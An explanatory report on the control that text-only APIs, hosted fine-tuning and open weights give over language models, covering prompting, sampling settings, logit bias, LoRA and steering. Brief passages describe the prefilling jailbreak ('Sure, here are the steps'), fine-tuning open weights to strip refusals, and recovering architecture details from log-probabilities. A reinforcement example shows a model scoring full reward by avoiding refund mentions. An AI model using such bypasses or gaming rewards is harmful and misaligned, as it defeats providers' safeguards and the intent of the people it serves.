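# What API, fine-tuning and open-weight access let users control in a language model

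## Where each control method acts, and what each level of access exposes

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. A developer trains it on a very large body of writing, then trains it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The result is a set of numbers, called weights, and a program that runs them. People who build on such a model usually want to change its behavior somewhat, for example to make it more formal or stricter about one topic. Prompting does this by changing the text that goes into the model. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on chosen examples. Activation steering changes the activations, the numbers the model computes inside its layers while it processes a text, without changing the text or the weights.

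Which of these methods a person can use depends on their access to the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to the models over the internet. Such models are closed, and the company that runs one, its provider, decides what outsiders may do with it. Other developers, such as Meta with its Llama models, publish the weights for anyone to download and run, which makes the models open-weight. Most people reach a closed model through a text-only API, an interface that takes text and a few settings and returns text. Some can also use a hosted fine-tuning service, which trains a private variant on examples they upload and runs it for them.

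### The path of a request

Suppose a shop uses a model to answer complaints, and a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The shop's software sends the complaint to the provider with a system prompt, a standing instruction that tells the model whom it is answering for and how to answer. The provider's server joins the two into one text, and a tokenizer splits that text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The list for Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model with about 70 billion weights, has roughly 128,000 entries.

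Each token then becomes a vector, a row of numbers looked up in a table that is itself part of the weights. In Llama 3.3 70B the vector has 8,192 numbers, and it passes through 80 layers. Every layer combines it with information from the tokens before it and adds the outcome back:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l); W(l))

Here h(l) stands for the activations, the vectors that enter layer l, W(l) for that layer's weights, and f for the layer's computation. The weights stay the same from one request to the next, while the activations change with the text. Counting only the vectors that pass from layer to layer, Llama 3.3 70B computes about 650,000 activation values per token, so a complaint and system prompt totaling 1,000 tokens produce about 650 million.

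After the last layer the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by one more table of weights, U. That gives the logits, z = U·h, one score for every token on the list. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how predictable the choice is. The server draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the layers again for the next one, until the model produces an end marker.

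A provider may also run safety classifiers, which are separate models that can check the prompt before it reaches the language model and the reply before it reaches the customer. A refusal can therefore come from the language model or from a classifier, and someone who sees only the final text cannot always tell which.

### Where prompting, fine-tuning and steering act

Suppose the shop wants its replies to be more formal. With prompting, it adds a sentence to the system prompt. The extra tokens change all the activations computed after them, but the same weights do the computing, and the shop has no say over what happens between the sentence and the reply. With fine-tuning, it collects a few hundred replies in the right tone and has someone train the model until such replies become more probable. Training replaces W with W + ΔW, and the change then applies to every request. (A common, cheaper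 variant leaves W frozen and trains a small set of extra weights, an adapter.) With steering, someone adds a vector to the activations at a chosen layer while the model runs:

h(l) → h(l) + α·v

The steering vector v is a direction associated with formality. A researcher can find it by comparing the model's activations on formal and informal text. α sets the strength, and setting it to zero immediately restores the original model.

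Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, compare a model's possible behaviour to a landscape. The weights fix the terrain, and the activations are the path a particular text takes across it. Fine-tuning reshapes the terrain, prompting moves the starting point, and steering pushes the path sideways. They therefore recommend changing the weights when a change should be global, lasting and general. They recommend prompting for quick, exploratory work because it needs no training, but it controls the model only indirectly, through language, and small differences in wording or the order of examples can disrupt that control. They recommend steering for temporary or conditional changes where the original model has to stay intact.

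The advice is based on earlier studies rather than new experiments, and Ostermann and colleagues call their ratings of the methods indicative. They also warn of side effects, because a model's activations often represent several concepts in overlapping directions. Pushing the activations towards formality, for example, may also change something else.

Prompt tuning falls between prompting and fine-tuning. An algorithm learns a few vectors and places them before the input's token vectors, while the model's weights stay frozen. Despite its name, the technique isn't available to someone who can only send text, because the learned vectors need not match any words that person could type, and learning them requires gradients (the values a training algorithm uses to decide which way to adjust each number).

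### Three levels of access

A user with a text-only API controls the input text and a few sampling settings, and receives the sampled text. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities computed from the logits, for the chosen tokens and a few runners-up. Providers can later remove this access. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, supports neither log-probabilities nor a custom temperature.

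Providers have a reason to be careful about returning log-probabilities. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack by Carlini and colleagues (2024) that uses them to recover details of a closed model's architecture. The list of logits may be 100,000 numbers long, but because z = U·h, each logit is a combination of the few thousand numbers in the final vector h. Logit lists from different prompts therefore fill only as many dimensions as h has, and an attacker who collects enough of them can learn its size.

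Hosted fine-tuning also lets customers change a model's weights, but only indirectly. The customer supplies examples, the host runs the training, and the customer then sends text to the tuned model much as before. If the model is closed, the customer cannot see the new weights or edit them directly. The host also decides which models are eligible, which training methods it offers and how long the service lasts. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* now opens with a notice that the company is winding the platform down and has closed it to new users. OpenAI will restrict the creation of self-serve training jobs from 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

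Someone who has the weights can inspect and overwrite them, along with the model's logits, activations and gradients. The download does not include the provider's external filters. OpenAI notes in the model card for gpt-oss, its open-weight model family, that some developers will have to build extra safeguards to match the protections around its hosted models. It also says that a determined attacker could fine-tune the model to bypass its refusals, and that OpenAI could neither add further protections nor revoke access.

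Each control method needs write access at one point on the path, so the levels sort the methods as follows.

| Access | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only API | Yes | No | No |
| Hosted fine-tuning service | Yes | Yes, for the models and training methods the host offers | No |
| Open weights | Yes | Yes, by any method the user has the hardware for | Yes |

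Research on auditing divides access into black-box, grey-box and white-box levels. Charnock and colleagues use these levels for outside evaluators who test a model for dangerous capabilities, and the boundaries differ from those in the table. Black-box access means sending queries and examining outputs, much as with a text-only API. But evaluators may also get things that customers do not, such as a version of the model without harmlessness training, the raw text of its reasoning, or a switch that turns off the safety classifiers. Grey-box access includes both fine-tuning on one's own data and viewing some activations, whereas customers of a hosted fine-tuning service can train the model but cannot see its activations. White-box access lets evaluators read activations and change them, as steering requires, and train with their own loss function (the formula that defines what training rewards).

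### Cases that blur the levels

Publishing the weights gives control only to those who run them. Stored at two bytes per weight, Llama 3.3 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, more than an ordinary graphics card can hold, and DeepSeek-V3, another open-weight model, has 671 billion weights. Many people therefore use open-weight models through a cloud company's API, which takes text and returns text. They can write prompts and adjust whatever settings the host passes on, which is no more control than customers of a closed model have. But they can switch to another host that offers the same weights, or rent a machine and load the weights themselves. Switching sellers does much less for customers of a closed model. OpenAI's models, for example, have also been on sale through Amazon's Bedrock service since June 2026, but still through an API that OpenAI or its partner controls.

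Some companies offer hosted fine-tuning for open-weight models. While the work stays on the host's servers, the customer is in the middle row of the table, limited to the models and methods the host offers. Some hosts let the customer download the resulting adapter. The customer can then combine it with the public base weights to run and steer the tuned model elsewhere.

A hosted service can also expose activations. In December 2024 Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), launched Ember. Contrary Research, a site run by an investment firm, describes Ember as a hosted API for controlling a model's features, internal units that Goodfire extracts from the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. Llama's weights are open, so Goodfire needed nobody's permission to look inside the model, but customers can steer it without having the weights themselves.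 Charnock and colleagues make the general point for evaluators that a developer can offer some grey-box and white-box tools through an API while keeping the weights on its own servers. The "no" under steering for the first two rows therefore describes what providers ordinarily sell, and a provider could change it.

Outside evaluators are the other exception, because a provider may give them access it withholds from customers. In practice, they have often received little additional access. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators are frequently limited to black-box access, and that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Arrangements became closer in the autumn of 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from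 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access. In November, OpenAI announced a programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months under scoped rules of access. However, NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that many safety researchers thought the programme was much narrower than OpenAI had promised.

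### Two meanings of "steering"

OpenAI released "mid-turn steering", an API feature, on 3 September 2026 alongside GPT-6 Astra. Despite its name, the feature works on text, according to OpenAI's documentation page, *Mid-turn steering*. A user can send another message while the model is still working on a long task. In the documentation's example, the model is drafting a plan for a task-tracking app when the user adds that one developer should be able to finish it in two weeks.

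The server queues the new message, lets the current piece of output and any tool work already running on OpenAI's side finish, then starts a new response with the message included in the input. Output that the user's application has already received and actions already taken don't change. The instruction that carries the message has fields for its type, the identifier of the running response, and the input, which must be text or a list of user messages. It has no field for a vector, a layer or a strength. On this path, mid-turn steering is therefore prompting while a response is running. The message enters as tokens, like any other prompt, and changes the activations only by changing the input.

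This use of "steering" is older than the API feature. *Mid-Turn Steering in Codex CLI* (2026), a post on a developer's blog, reports that OpenAI's command-line coding tool gained the same kind of feature, called "Steer Mode", in January 2026, and that it later became the default. OpenAI's changelog uses a still looser term, "steerability", for one of GPT-5.1's strengths, where it probably means little more than following instructions well. A developer who searches a provider's documentation for "steering" will therefore find instructions for sending text, and should check for some way to read or set activations before assuming that a closed model supports the technique in the table's last column.

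## What a text-only API lets users control

Customers of a text-only API can now give the model new instructions partway through a conversation as well as at the start. But they have less control through settings than they used to, because by late 2026 the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer supported the settings that affect how the next token is chosen.

### Instructions and examples

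The system prompt is the customer's main tool, and Claude, GPT and Gemini all accept one. The shop with the broken kettle might write that replies should be formal, stay under 120 words and never promise a refund before staff approve it. The model then receives those instructions with every complaint. Developers used to make output more predictable by changing settings, but Google now advises them to write explicit rules in the system prompt.

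Examples help where rules are hard to put into words. The shop can paste twenty old complaints into the prompt, each with a reply it liked, and the model will tend to reply in the same manner. The shop pays for those tokens in every request. OpenAI's specifications page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens, so twenty examples of 200 tokens each add four cents to every reply. The cost falls to a tenth if the server has cached the examples, meaning it has stored its computations for the opening of the text and can reuse them when the next request opens identically.

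Caching is also one reason to add instructions late. If the conversation turns from the kettle to a warranty claim, for which the shop has other rules, editing the system prompt would change the opening of the text, and the server would have to process everything after it again. With Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, Anthropic introduced system messages that a customer can place after a user's turn, which leaves the earlier text cached (Anthropic, *Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). A beta feature from September limits such a message to a single turn. With OpenAI's mid-turn steering, new text can arrive even while the model is still working.

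Editing a conversation has become harder than adding to it. Claude returns its reasoning in "thinking blocks", which the customer's software sends back with the next message so that the model keeps its earlier reasoning. From Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, Anthropic rejects any request that includes such a block after the customer has changed the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message. Customers who used to correct or trim old turns must now leave them unchanged or give up the reasoning that followed them.

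### Reasoning effort and output formats

Most current flagship models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and customers can set how much. Claude customers used to set a reasoning budget in tokens, such as 10,000. Anthropic deprecated that setting with Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and has rejected it on every Opus model from 4.7 on. Customers now choose an effort level from "low" to "max". Google made a similar change, and its *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to replace their token budget with "low", "medium" or "high".

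A level is a looser control than a number because the provider decides what it means for each model. Anthropic changed the number of tokens behind each level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level, and its default is "medium" rather than "high". Customers can't turn reasoning off in Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, though some of OpenAI's smaller GPT-6 models still offer a "none" level. Customers can cap the total output length, but the cap covers both reasoning and answer, so a low cap may cut the answer short.

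The firmest guarantee customers have gained is over output format. All three companies offer structured outputs, for which the shop supplies a schema describing the fields it wants back, such as a complaint category, a yes or no on the refund, and the reply itself. The server typically turns the schema into a grammar and, at each step, rules out every token that would break it, in effect setting those tokens' logits to minus infinity. The provider does therefore intervene on the logits for its customers, but only to fix the form of the answer, so the refund field will contain a yes or a no but may contain the wrong one.

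A tool is a function in the customer's own software that the model can call, such as one that looks up an order. The shop could once use the API to force the model to call a particular tool, but Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 reject that option. Anthropic advises customers to describe in the prompt when the tool applies instead. If every reply depends on the order record, it is safer for the shop's software to look up the record first and paste it into the prompt.

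### Sampling settings and prefilling

Besides temperature, users can set top_k and top_p, which limit the tokens the model can choose from. Top_k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top_p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, a top_k of 2 keeps the first two, and a top_p of 0.9 keeps the first three. Developers lowered these values for tasks such as sorting complaints, where the same input should get the same label, and raised them for variety.

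Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, was the first Claude model to reject non-default values of all three, and Anthropic extended the rule to Sonnet 5 in June and Haiku 5.5 in October. Google (2026) deprecated the same settings on 21 July. On Gemini 3.6 Flash, a request with a temperature of 0 still succeeds, but the value has no effect, and Google plans to return an error in later generations. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top_p and log-probabilities whenever reasoning effort is not "none", which rules them out entirely on GPT-6 Astra.

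Anthropic and Google announced these removals without giving a reason. OpenAI's rule suggests that the settings conflict with reasoning, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.7 rejected custom values even though it ran without reasoning unless the customer asked for it. Watermarking may be another reason. A text watermark usually steers the random choice of tokens into a pattern that a detector can find later, and Anthropic warned in November that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might lack its watermark if the request changes the sampling settings. That warning came after the removal, and Anthropic doesn't connect the two.

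Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer. The customer ends the request with an unfinished turn in the model's name, and the model continues it. If a shop prefills "Dear Ms Okafor, I am sorry that", the reply can't begin with a remark about how the model will help. Anthropic ended support for prefilling with Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and Claude Fable 5 and Haiku 5.5 can return an error if a request includes a prefill. Google did the same for Gemini in July. In Google's example, a request now produces an error if the user asks for a translation of "Hello world" and the model's turn already contains "Translation:". Google recommends system instructions or structured outputs instead. OpenAI's chat API treats a final model turn as finished, so GPT customers had less to lose.

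Again the companies gave no reason. Attackers also used prefilling, because a model is less likely to refuse when its answer already opens with "Sure, here are the steps." Prefilling fits awkwardly with models that reason before they write the answer. Either problem could have influenced the decision.

### Logit bias

Logit bias acts on the scores themselves. The customer names a token and a number, and the server adds the number to that token's logit at every step. Suppose that only two tokens are in play, "sorry" with a logit of 2.0 and "regret" with 1.0, and that the temperature is 1:

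p(sorry) = e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.0) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73

That leaves 0.27 for "regret". The shop prefers the more formal word and adds 2 to its logit, which becomes 3.0:

p(regret) = e^3.0 / (e^2.0 + e^3.0) = 20.09 / (7.39 + 20.09) ≈ 0.73

The two probabilities have swapped because only the difference between the logits matters, and it has gone from 1 in favour of "sorry" to 1 in favour of "regret". Adding a bias of b multiplies a token's odds by e^b at this temperature, so a bias of 2 makes the odds about 7.4 times as large. A large negative bias bans the token in practice. The tool is crude because the bias applies wherever the token might appear, and a word may correspond to different tokens depending on whether it is capitalised or follows a space.

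OpenAI's older chat models accept a logit bias. Its reasoning models from o1 to GPT-5.2 reject it, and nothing in the GPT-6 guide suggests that support has returned. The Claude and Gemini APIs don't offer a logit bias for their current models. Gemini did have two similar settings, the frequency and presence penalties, which lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Custom values for these now cause an error, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*.

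| Control | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and examples | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New instructions mid-conversation | Yes, as system messages | Yes, even during a response | Yes, in a new turn |
| Reasoning effort | "low" to "max", no "off" | "low" to "max", no "off" | "low" to "high" |
| Structured outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Temperature, top_p, top_k | No | No | No |
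| Logit bias | No | No sign of it | No |
| Prefilling | No | No | No |

Google's rules on sampling settings and prefilling apply to all Gemini models after 3.6 Flash, and so to Gemini 4.

### Steering at the logits

Logit bias can control a text's style, as well as individual words, if the tokens are chosen well. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, January 2026) presents SWAI, a method that does this for qualities such as reading level and politeness without training a model or changing its activations.

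An and colleagues start by building a table of token scores. For each token, they count how often it appears in text with the target style and in text without it, then take the logarithm of the ratio of its odds in the first to its odds in the second. They divide this log-odds ratio by its standard error so that rare words don't score high by chance. Suppose "regret" appears 40 times in 100,000 tokens of formal text and 5 times in 100,000 tokens of informal text. Its log-odds ratio is about 2.0 and its standard error about 0.46, so its score is 4.4. A word that appears twice in the formal text and never in the informal text has a higher log-odds ratio, about 4.6, but its standard error is about 7.1, so its score is only 0.65.

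At each generation step, SWAI takes the 100 most probable tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores. The text should remain fluent because the boost goes only to tokens that were already plausible.

An and colleagues tested this on two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B, and had GPT-4o judge whether the output matched the target. The larger model hit the target reading level 84.5% of the time with SWAI and 37.1% with prompting, which is barely better than guessing among the three levels. For politeness, it scored 77.2% with SWAI and 56.7% with prompting, though the steered text was less fluent by the usual measure. Three human readers recognised the intended reading level in 63% to 78% of the steered texts, depending on the level. The table of scores mattered more than the boost. When An and colleagues steered towards elementary text with the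 scores for advanced text, accuracy at that level fell from 91.7% to 9.5%. The strength of the bias also affected reading-level accuracy, which was 64.7% with a bias of 1.0 and also lower with biases above 1.5.

The comparison with prompting used two Llama base models, which have had no training in following instructions, so prompting was bound to do badly. The gap would probably be much smaller on an instruction-trained model like Claude.

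An and colleagues describe SWAI as needing only access to output logits, but none of the APIs in the table gives that. The method has to read the leading candidates at every step and change their scores before the server draws a token. Where an API still offers a fixed logit bias, a customer could use it to boost a list of formal words throughout the reply, but the list couldn't adapt to the candidates at each step. A customer could imitate SWAI more closely by generating one token at a time, each time requesting log-probabilities, adjusting them locally, drawing a token, and sending the reply so far back as a prefill. But a 300-token reply would take 300 requests, OpenAI returned at most 20 candidates even where it offered log-probabilities, and Claude and Gemini now reject the prefill.

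An and colleagues also warn that someone could build the score table from harmful text, and that misuse is easier because the method needs few resources. A provider could see this as another reason to keep the logits on its own servers.

### The provider's rules come first

A customer's prompt works only within limits that the provider sets, some of them through training. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describe how the companies' models should behave, put the company's own rules above the instructions of the business that writes the system prompt, and generally put that business's instructions above the end user's. For example, a shop can tell its assistant not to discuss competitors, but can't authorise it to help with a cyberattack.

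Other limits are outside the model, so users can't change them by prompting. Claude Opus 5.5 comes with classifiers for cybersecurity and biology, and the service may also decline requests that push the model to reproduce its internal reasoning. The customer then receives a response marked as a refusal, with the policy area that triggered it. The customer can show the refusal to the user or retry the request on another model, including one that Anthropic recommends for that kind of refusal. Since September, Anthropic has charged for refusals in categories where it measures few false positives, such as biology, even when the model has produced no output.

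The rules also apply to the customer's own customers. A company that resells access to Claude can now tell Anthropic which end customer each request comes from, so Anthropic can restrict that customer alone. Previously, a safety action could affect the reseller's whole organisation.

### When a model version retires

Prompts take work to tune, and that work is tied to a version of the model. To keep behaviour consistent, developers can select a snapshot, a fixed version of an OpenAI model, but only for as long as OpenAI runs it. The GPT-5 snapshots of August 2025 will shut down on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after their release, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. OpenAI gave six months' notice, the minimum it promises for generally available models. Specialised variants get at least three months' notice, and preview models may get as little as two weeks.

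Other providers retire models sooner. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after releasing it and two months after announcing the retirement, though researchers can apply for continued access. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August and deprecated it on 8 October. It now automatically routes requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so software written for the old version keeps running but gets its answers from a different model. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October and deprecated it on 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects companies' release notes.

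A replacement model may respond differently to the same prompt. Claude Opus 5 checks its own work without being told to, so Anthropic advises customers to delete instructions to double-check, which now cause too much checking. Its answers are longer than those of earlier Opus models, and lowering the effort setting doesn't reliably shorten them, so customers have to ask for shorter answers in the prompt. GPT-6 Astra is more likely than its predecessors to stop and ask a question, and OpenAI supplies sample prompts to make it continue. Google Cloud tells customers that such changes are hard to predict without testing their prompts on the new version.

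OpenAI scheduled a shutdown on 30 November 2026 for its Evals platform, where developers measured how well prompts performed, and for the feature that stored reusable prompts on its servers. It recommends that developers move their prompts into their own code and their tests to Promptfoo, a separate testing tool.

### What customers build around the model

Customers build much of the control they lack inside the model into their own software. An input filter at the shop might remove card numbers from complaints and send legal threats straight to a person. An output filter might check that a reply names the right product and doesn't promise a refund above a set amount. These checks can be simple rules or a second model that evaluates the text. The shop owns them either way, and they keep working when the provider retires a model.

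When a reply fails the filter, the software can ask for another. If 70% of replies pass and attempts are independent, three in a row fail only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But a complaint that causes one bad reply is likely to cause another, so the true figure will be higher. A customer can also request several replies at once and let a classifier pick the most formal. This is a crude substitute for steering, and the customer pays for every discarded reply. Gemini once returned several replies to a single request, but Google doesn't support that setting on Gemini 3 and later.

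Anthropic also lets organisations with an enterprise plan connect a security server to Claude's chat and coding apps. Anthropic holds each prompt until that server allows or denies it. The feature, called "inference hooks", left beta in October 2026.

All these filters work on text, so they can block a prompt or discard a reply, but they don't alter the computation in between. They also can't inspect all of the reasoning, because Claude Fable 5 returns at most a summary of it.

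## What a hosted fine-tuning service lets users change

A hosted fine-tuning service changes the model itself by training it on the customer's examples, whereas a customer's own filters can reject a reply but leave the model unchanged. As of December 2026, the publicly documented services don't include GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so customers who want to train a closed model must use an older or smaller one.

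### From upload to endpoint

Suppose the shop wants a model that writes in its tone by default, without sending twenty sample replies with every complaint. It pairs old complaints with replies it approves of and saves them in a file, one pair per line. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. Google Cloud also advises putting quality before quantity and making the examples resemble real requests. If the shop's live requests include an order record, the training examples should include one too.

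The shop uploads the file, picks a base model and a region, and can change three settings. The number of epochs is how many times training goes through the whole file. The adapter size determines how many parameters the host trains, and the learning rate multiplier determines how far each step moves them. Google recommends leaving all three at their defaults for a first job.

The host may screen the examples before it trains on them. When OpenAI began offering fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, it said it would run customers' training data through its moderation tools. OpenAI also tests the model after tuning, including on whether it still refuses harmful requests. In early 2026 a developer reported that a GPT-4.1 mini job had stopped at this test with an internal error.

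During training, the customer can follow the loss, a measure of the model's error, on the training examples and separate validation examples. If the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss rises, the model is probably memorising the shop's old letters. Google saves checkpoints, copies of the tuned model from partway through training, so the shop can go back to the best one or continue training from it later.

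The finished model appears at an endpoint, a private address in the shop's cloud account. Amazon has a similar arrangement on Bedrock, its service for using models from several companies. *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes a separate copy of the base model that only the customer can reach.

### Examples, preferences and rewards

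Google offers three training methods for Gemini, and they need different data.

| Method | What the customer supplies | Typical amount |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts, each with the right response | Hundreds to thousands |
| Preference tuning | Prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response | Hundreds to thousands |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning | Prompts and a way to score responses | Dozens to a few hundred |

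Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate approved replies. For each token of an approved reply, the host computes the probability p that the model gave it, and the loss is −log p. If the model gave the word "regret" in an approved reply a probability of 0.27, the loss for that token is 1.31. Training adjusts the adapter to reduce the loss, which would be 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. The method suits the shop because a tone is hard to define but easy to show with examples.

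Sometimes people can tell which of two replies is better but couldn't have written the better one. For preference tuning, the shop's staff would mark a preferred and a rejected reply to the same complaint, and the model learns to make the preferred kind more probable, as Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* explains. A common way to do this is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which several hosts offer. Its loss for one pair is:

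loss = −log σ(β · (m(preferred) − m(rejected)))

Here m is the change in a reply's log-probability since training began, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the loss depends on the difference in m between the preferred and rejected replies. Before training, m is zero for both replies, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training raises the preferred reply's log-probability by 4 and lowers the rejected one's by 6, the difference is 10. With β at 0.1, σ(1) is 0.73, so the loss drops to −log 0.73, or 0.31.

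Reinforcement fine-tuning doesn't require example answers. The model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward function scores them, and the host adjusts the adapter so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Google Cloud accepts up to 16 weighted reward functions, with scores from −1 to 1. They can compare the response with a reference, run the customer's Python code, call the customer's own server, or have another Gemini model grade the response. The shop might give a weight of 0.5 to following the refund policy, 0.3 to formality and 0.2 to length. A reply that scores 1, 0.4 and −1 on these would get a total reward of 0.5 + 0.12 − 0.2 = 0.42.

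The model may learn to score well on the function without doing what the shop intended. If the policy check only detects unauthorised refund promises, a reply that never mentions refunds gets full marks, even when the customer asked for a refund.

When a model reasons before answering, Google's supervised fine-tuning trains it only on the answer, whereas reinforcement fine-tuning trains it on the reasoning and the answer together. Google recommends reinforcement fine-tuning for tasks that take several steps or have answers a program can check, such as database queries.

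### How LoRA changes a model with few numbers

Hosts usually don't retrain all the weights. Google trains an adapter, and the standard technique is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). Take a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA freezes it and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + s · B · A

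A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and s is a fixed scale. The 8 is the rank, which hosts call the adapter size. Training changes only A and B, which together hold 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the original matrix. B starts as all zeros, so the tuned model is identical to the base model until the first training step.

For example, a rank-1 adapter on vectors of three numbers could have the row A = (0.5, 0, −1), the column B = (0.2, 0, −0.4) and s = 1. For the activations h = (2, 5, 0), A·h is 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 0 = 1, so the adapter adds 1 × B = (0.2, 0, −0.4) to the layer's output. For h = (2, 5, 1), A·h is 0 and the adapter adds nothing. A therefore detects a pattern in the activations, and B is the direction the output moves in when the pattern is present. A rank-8 adapter has eight such pairs for each matrix.

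An adapter of size 8 can change a matrix's output only by mixtures of eight directions, which restricts what it can learn. According to Google Cloud, a larger adapter can learn more complex tasks but needs more examples and more training time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google Cloud offered sizes from 1 to 16. Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, can reach higher quality but costs more to train and to run. Still, Hu and colleagues used small adapters to match full fine-tuning of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on several tasks, while training about one ten-thousandth as many numbers.

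Small adapters also make it practical for a host to serve many customers. Suppose a host attaches rank-8 adapters to two matrices in each of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B, one of 8,192 by 8,192 and one of 8,192 by 1,024. The adapters contain about 16.4 million numbers, which take up 33 megabytes at two bytes each, compared with 140 gigabytes for the model. A thousand customers with their own full copies would need 140 terabytes. With adapters, they can share one copy of the base model, and their adapters take up 33 gigabytes in total.

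### What the customer can't reach

The weights, activations and gradients stay on Google's servers, so customers can judge a tuned model only by its loss curves, evaluation scores and replies. If the shop's tuned model starts apologising for things that aren't the shop's fault, the shop can only add or delete examples, train again and compare the replies, because it has no way to find and remove the direction in B that causes the apologies.

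Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service can't freely write the training objective. Supervised and preference tuning use a fixed loss. For example, a shop tuning a model to answer complaints can't add a penalty that keeps the model close to the original on all other requests, as a researcher with the weights could. Reinforcement fine-tuning gives the customer the most control, since the reward can be any function the customer can program. But that function receives only the finished response, so it can't score the model's activations, and the host still chooses the algorithm that turns scores into updates.

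Customers usually can't download the adapter either, at least when the base model is closed. A Gemini tuning job gives them an endpoint rather than a file. Since November 2026 customers have been able to copy a tuned Gemini 3 model to Google's global servers, but the copy stays in Google's cloud. The file would be of little use elsewhere, because A and B do nothing without W. The file would also reveal the dimensions of the provider's weight matrices, which attackers have tried to work out from log-probabilities.

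### Who offers tuning in December 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it did the same for those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and the remaining customers can't create jobs from 6 January 2027. Customers had little choice of models by the time the closure began. One complained in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, that supervised tuning covered only GPT-4.1 variants and reinforcement tuning only o4-mini, a reasoning model from April 2025.

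A tuned model stops working when its base model is retired. According to OpenAI, tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini were due to end on 23 October 2026. On 14 October, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, along with models tuned from them, would end on 14 January 2027. A customer who starts a tuning job on the last possible day will therefore have the resulting model for little more than a week. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, which would return these customers to prompting. Some may be able to keep an old model running by buying dedicated capacity, but they have to ask OpenAI's sales team.

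OpenAI never added GPT-6.2 to the service, and Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, reports that it ruled out adding new models during the wind-down. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Foundry service, gave customers slightly longer. Those who had started tuning GPT-4o there by 31 March 2026 could keep training until at least the end of September, and Microsoft will run their tuned models until 31 March 2027, eleven weeks after OpenAI stops.

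Google, by contrast, has extended fine-tuning to newer models. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, supervised tuning became generally available for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite on 19 October 2026, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November, eleven weeks after that model's release. Reinforcement tuning covers fewer models, and Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists only 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite. All of these are the smaller, cheaper models of their generation. Google's release notes for the four Gemini 4 models list dozens of features, from file formats to caching, but not tuning.

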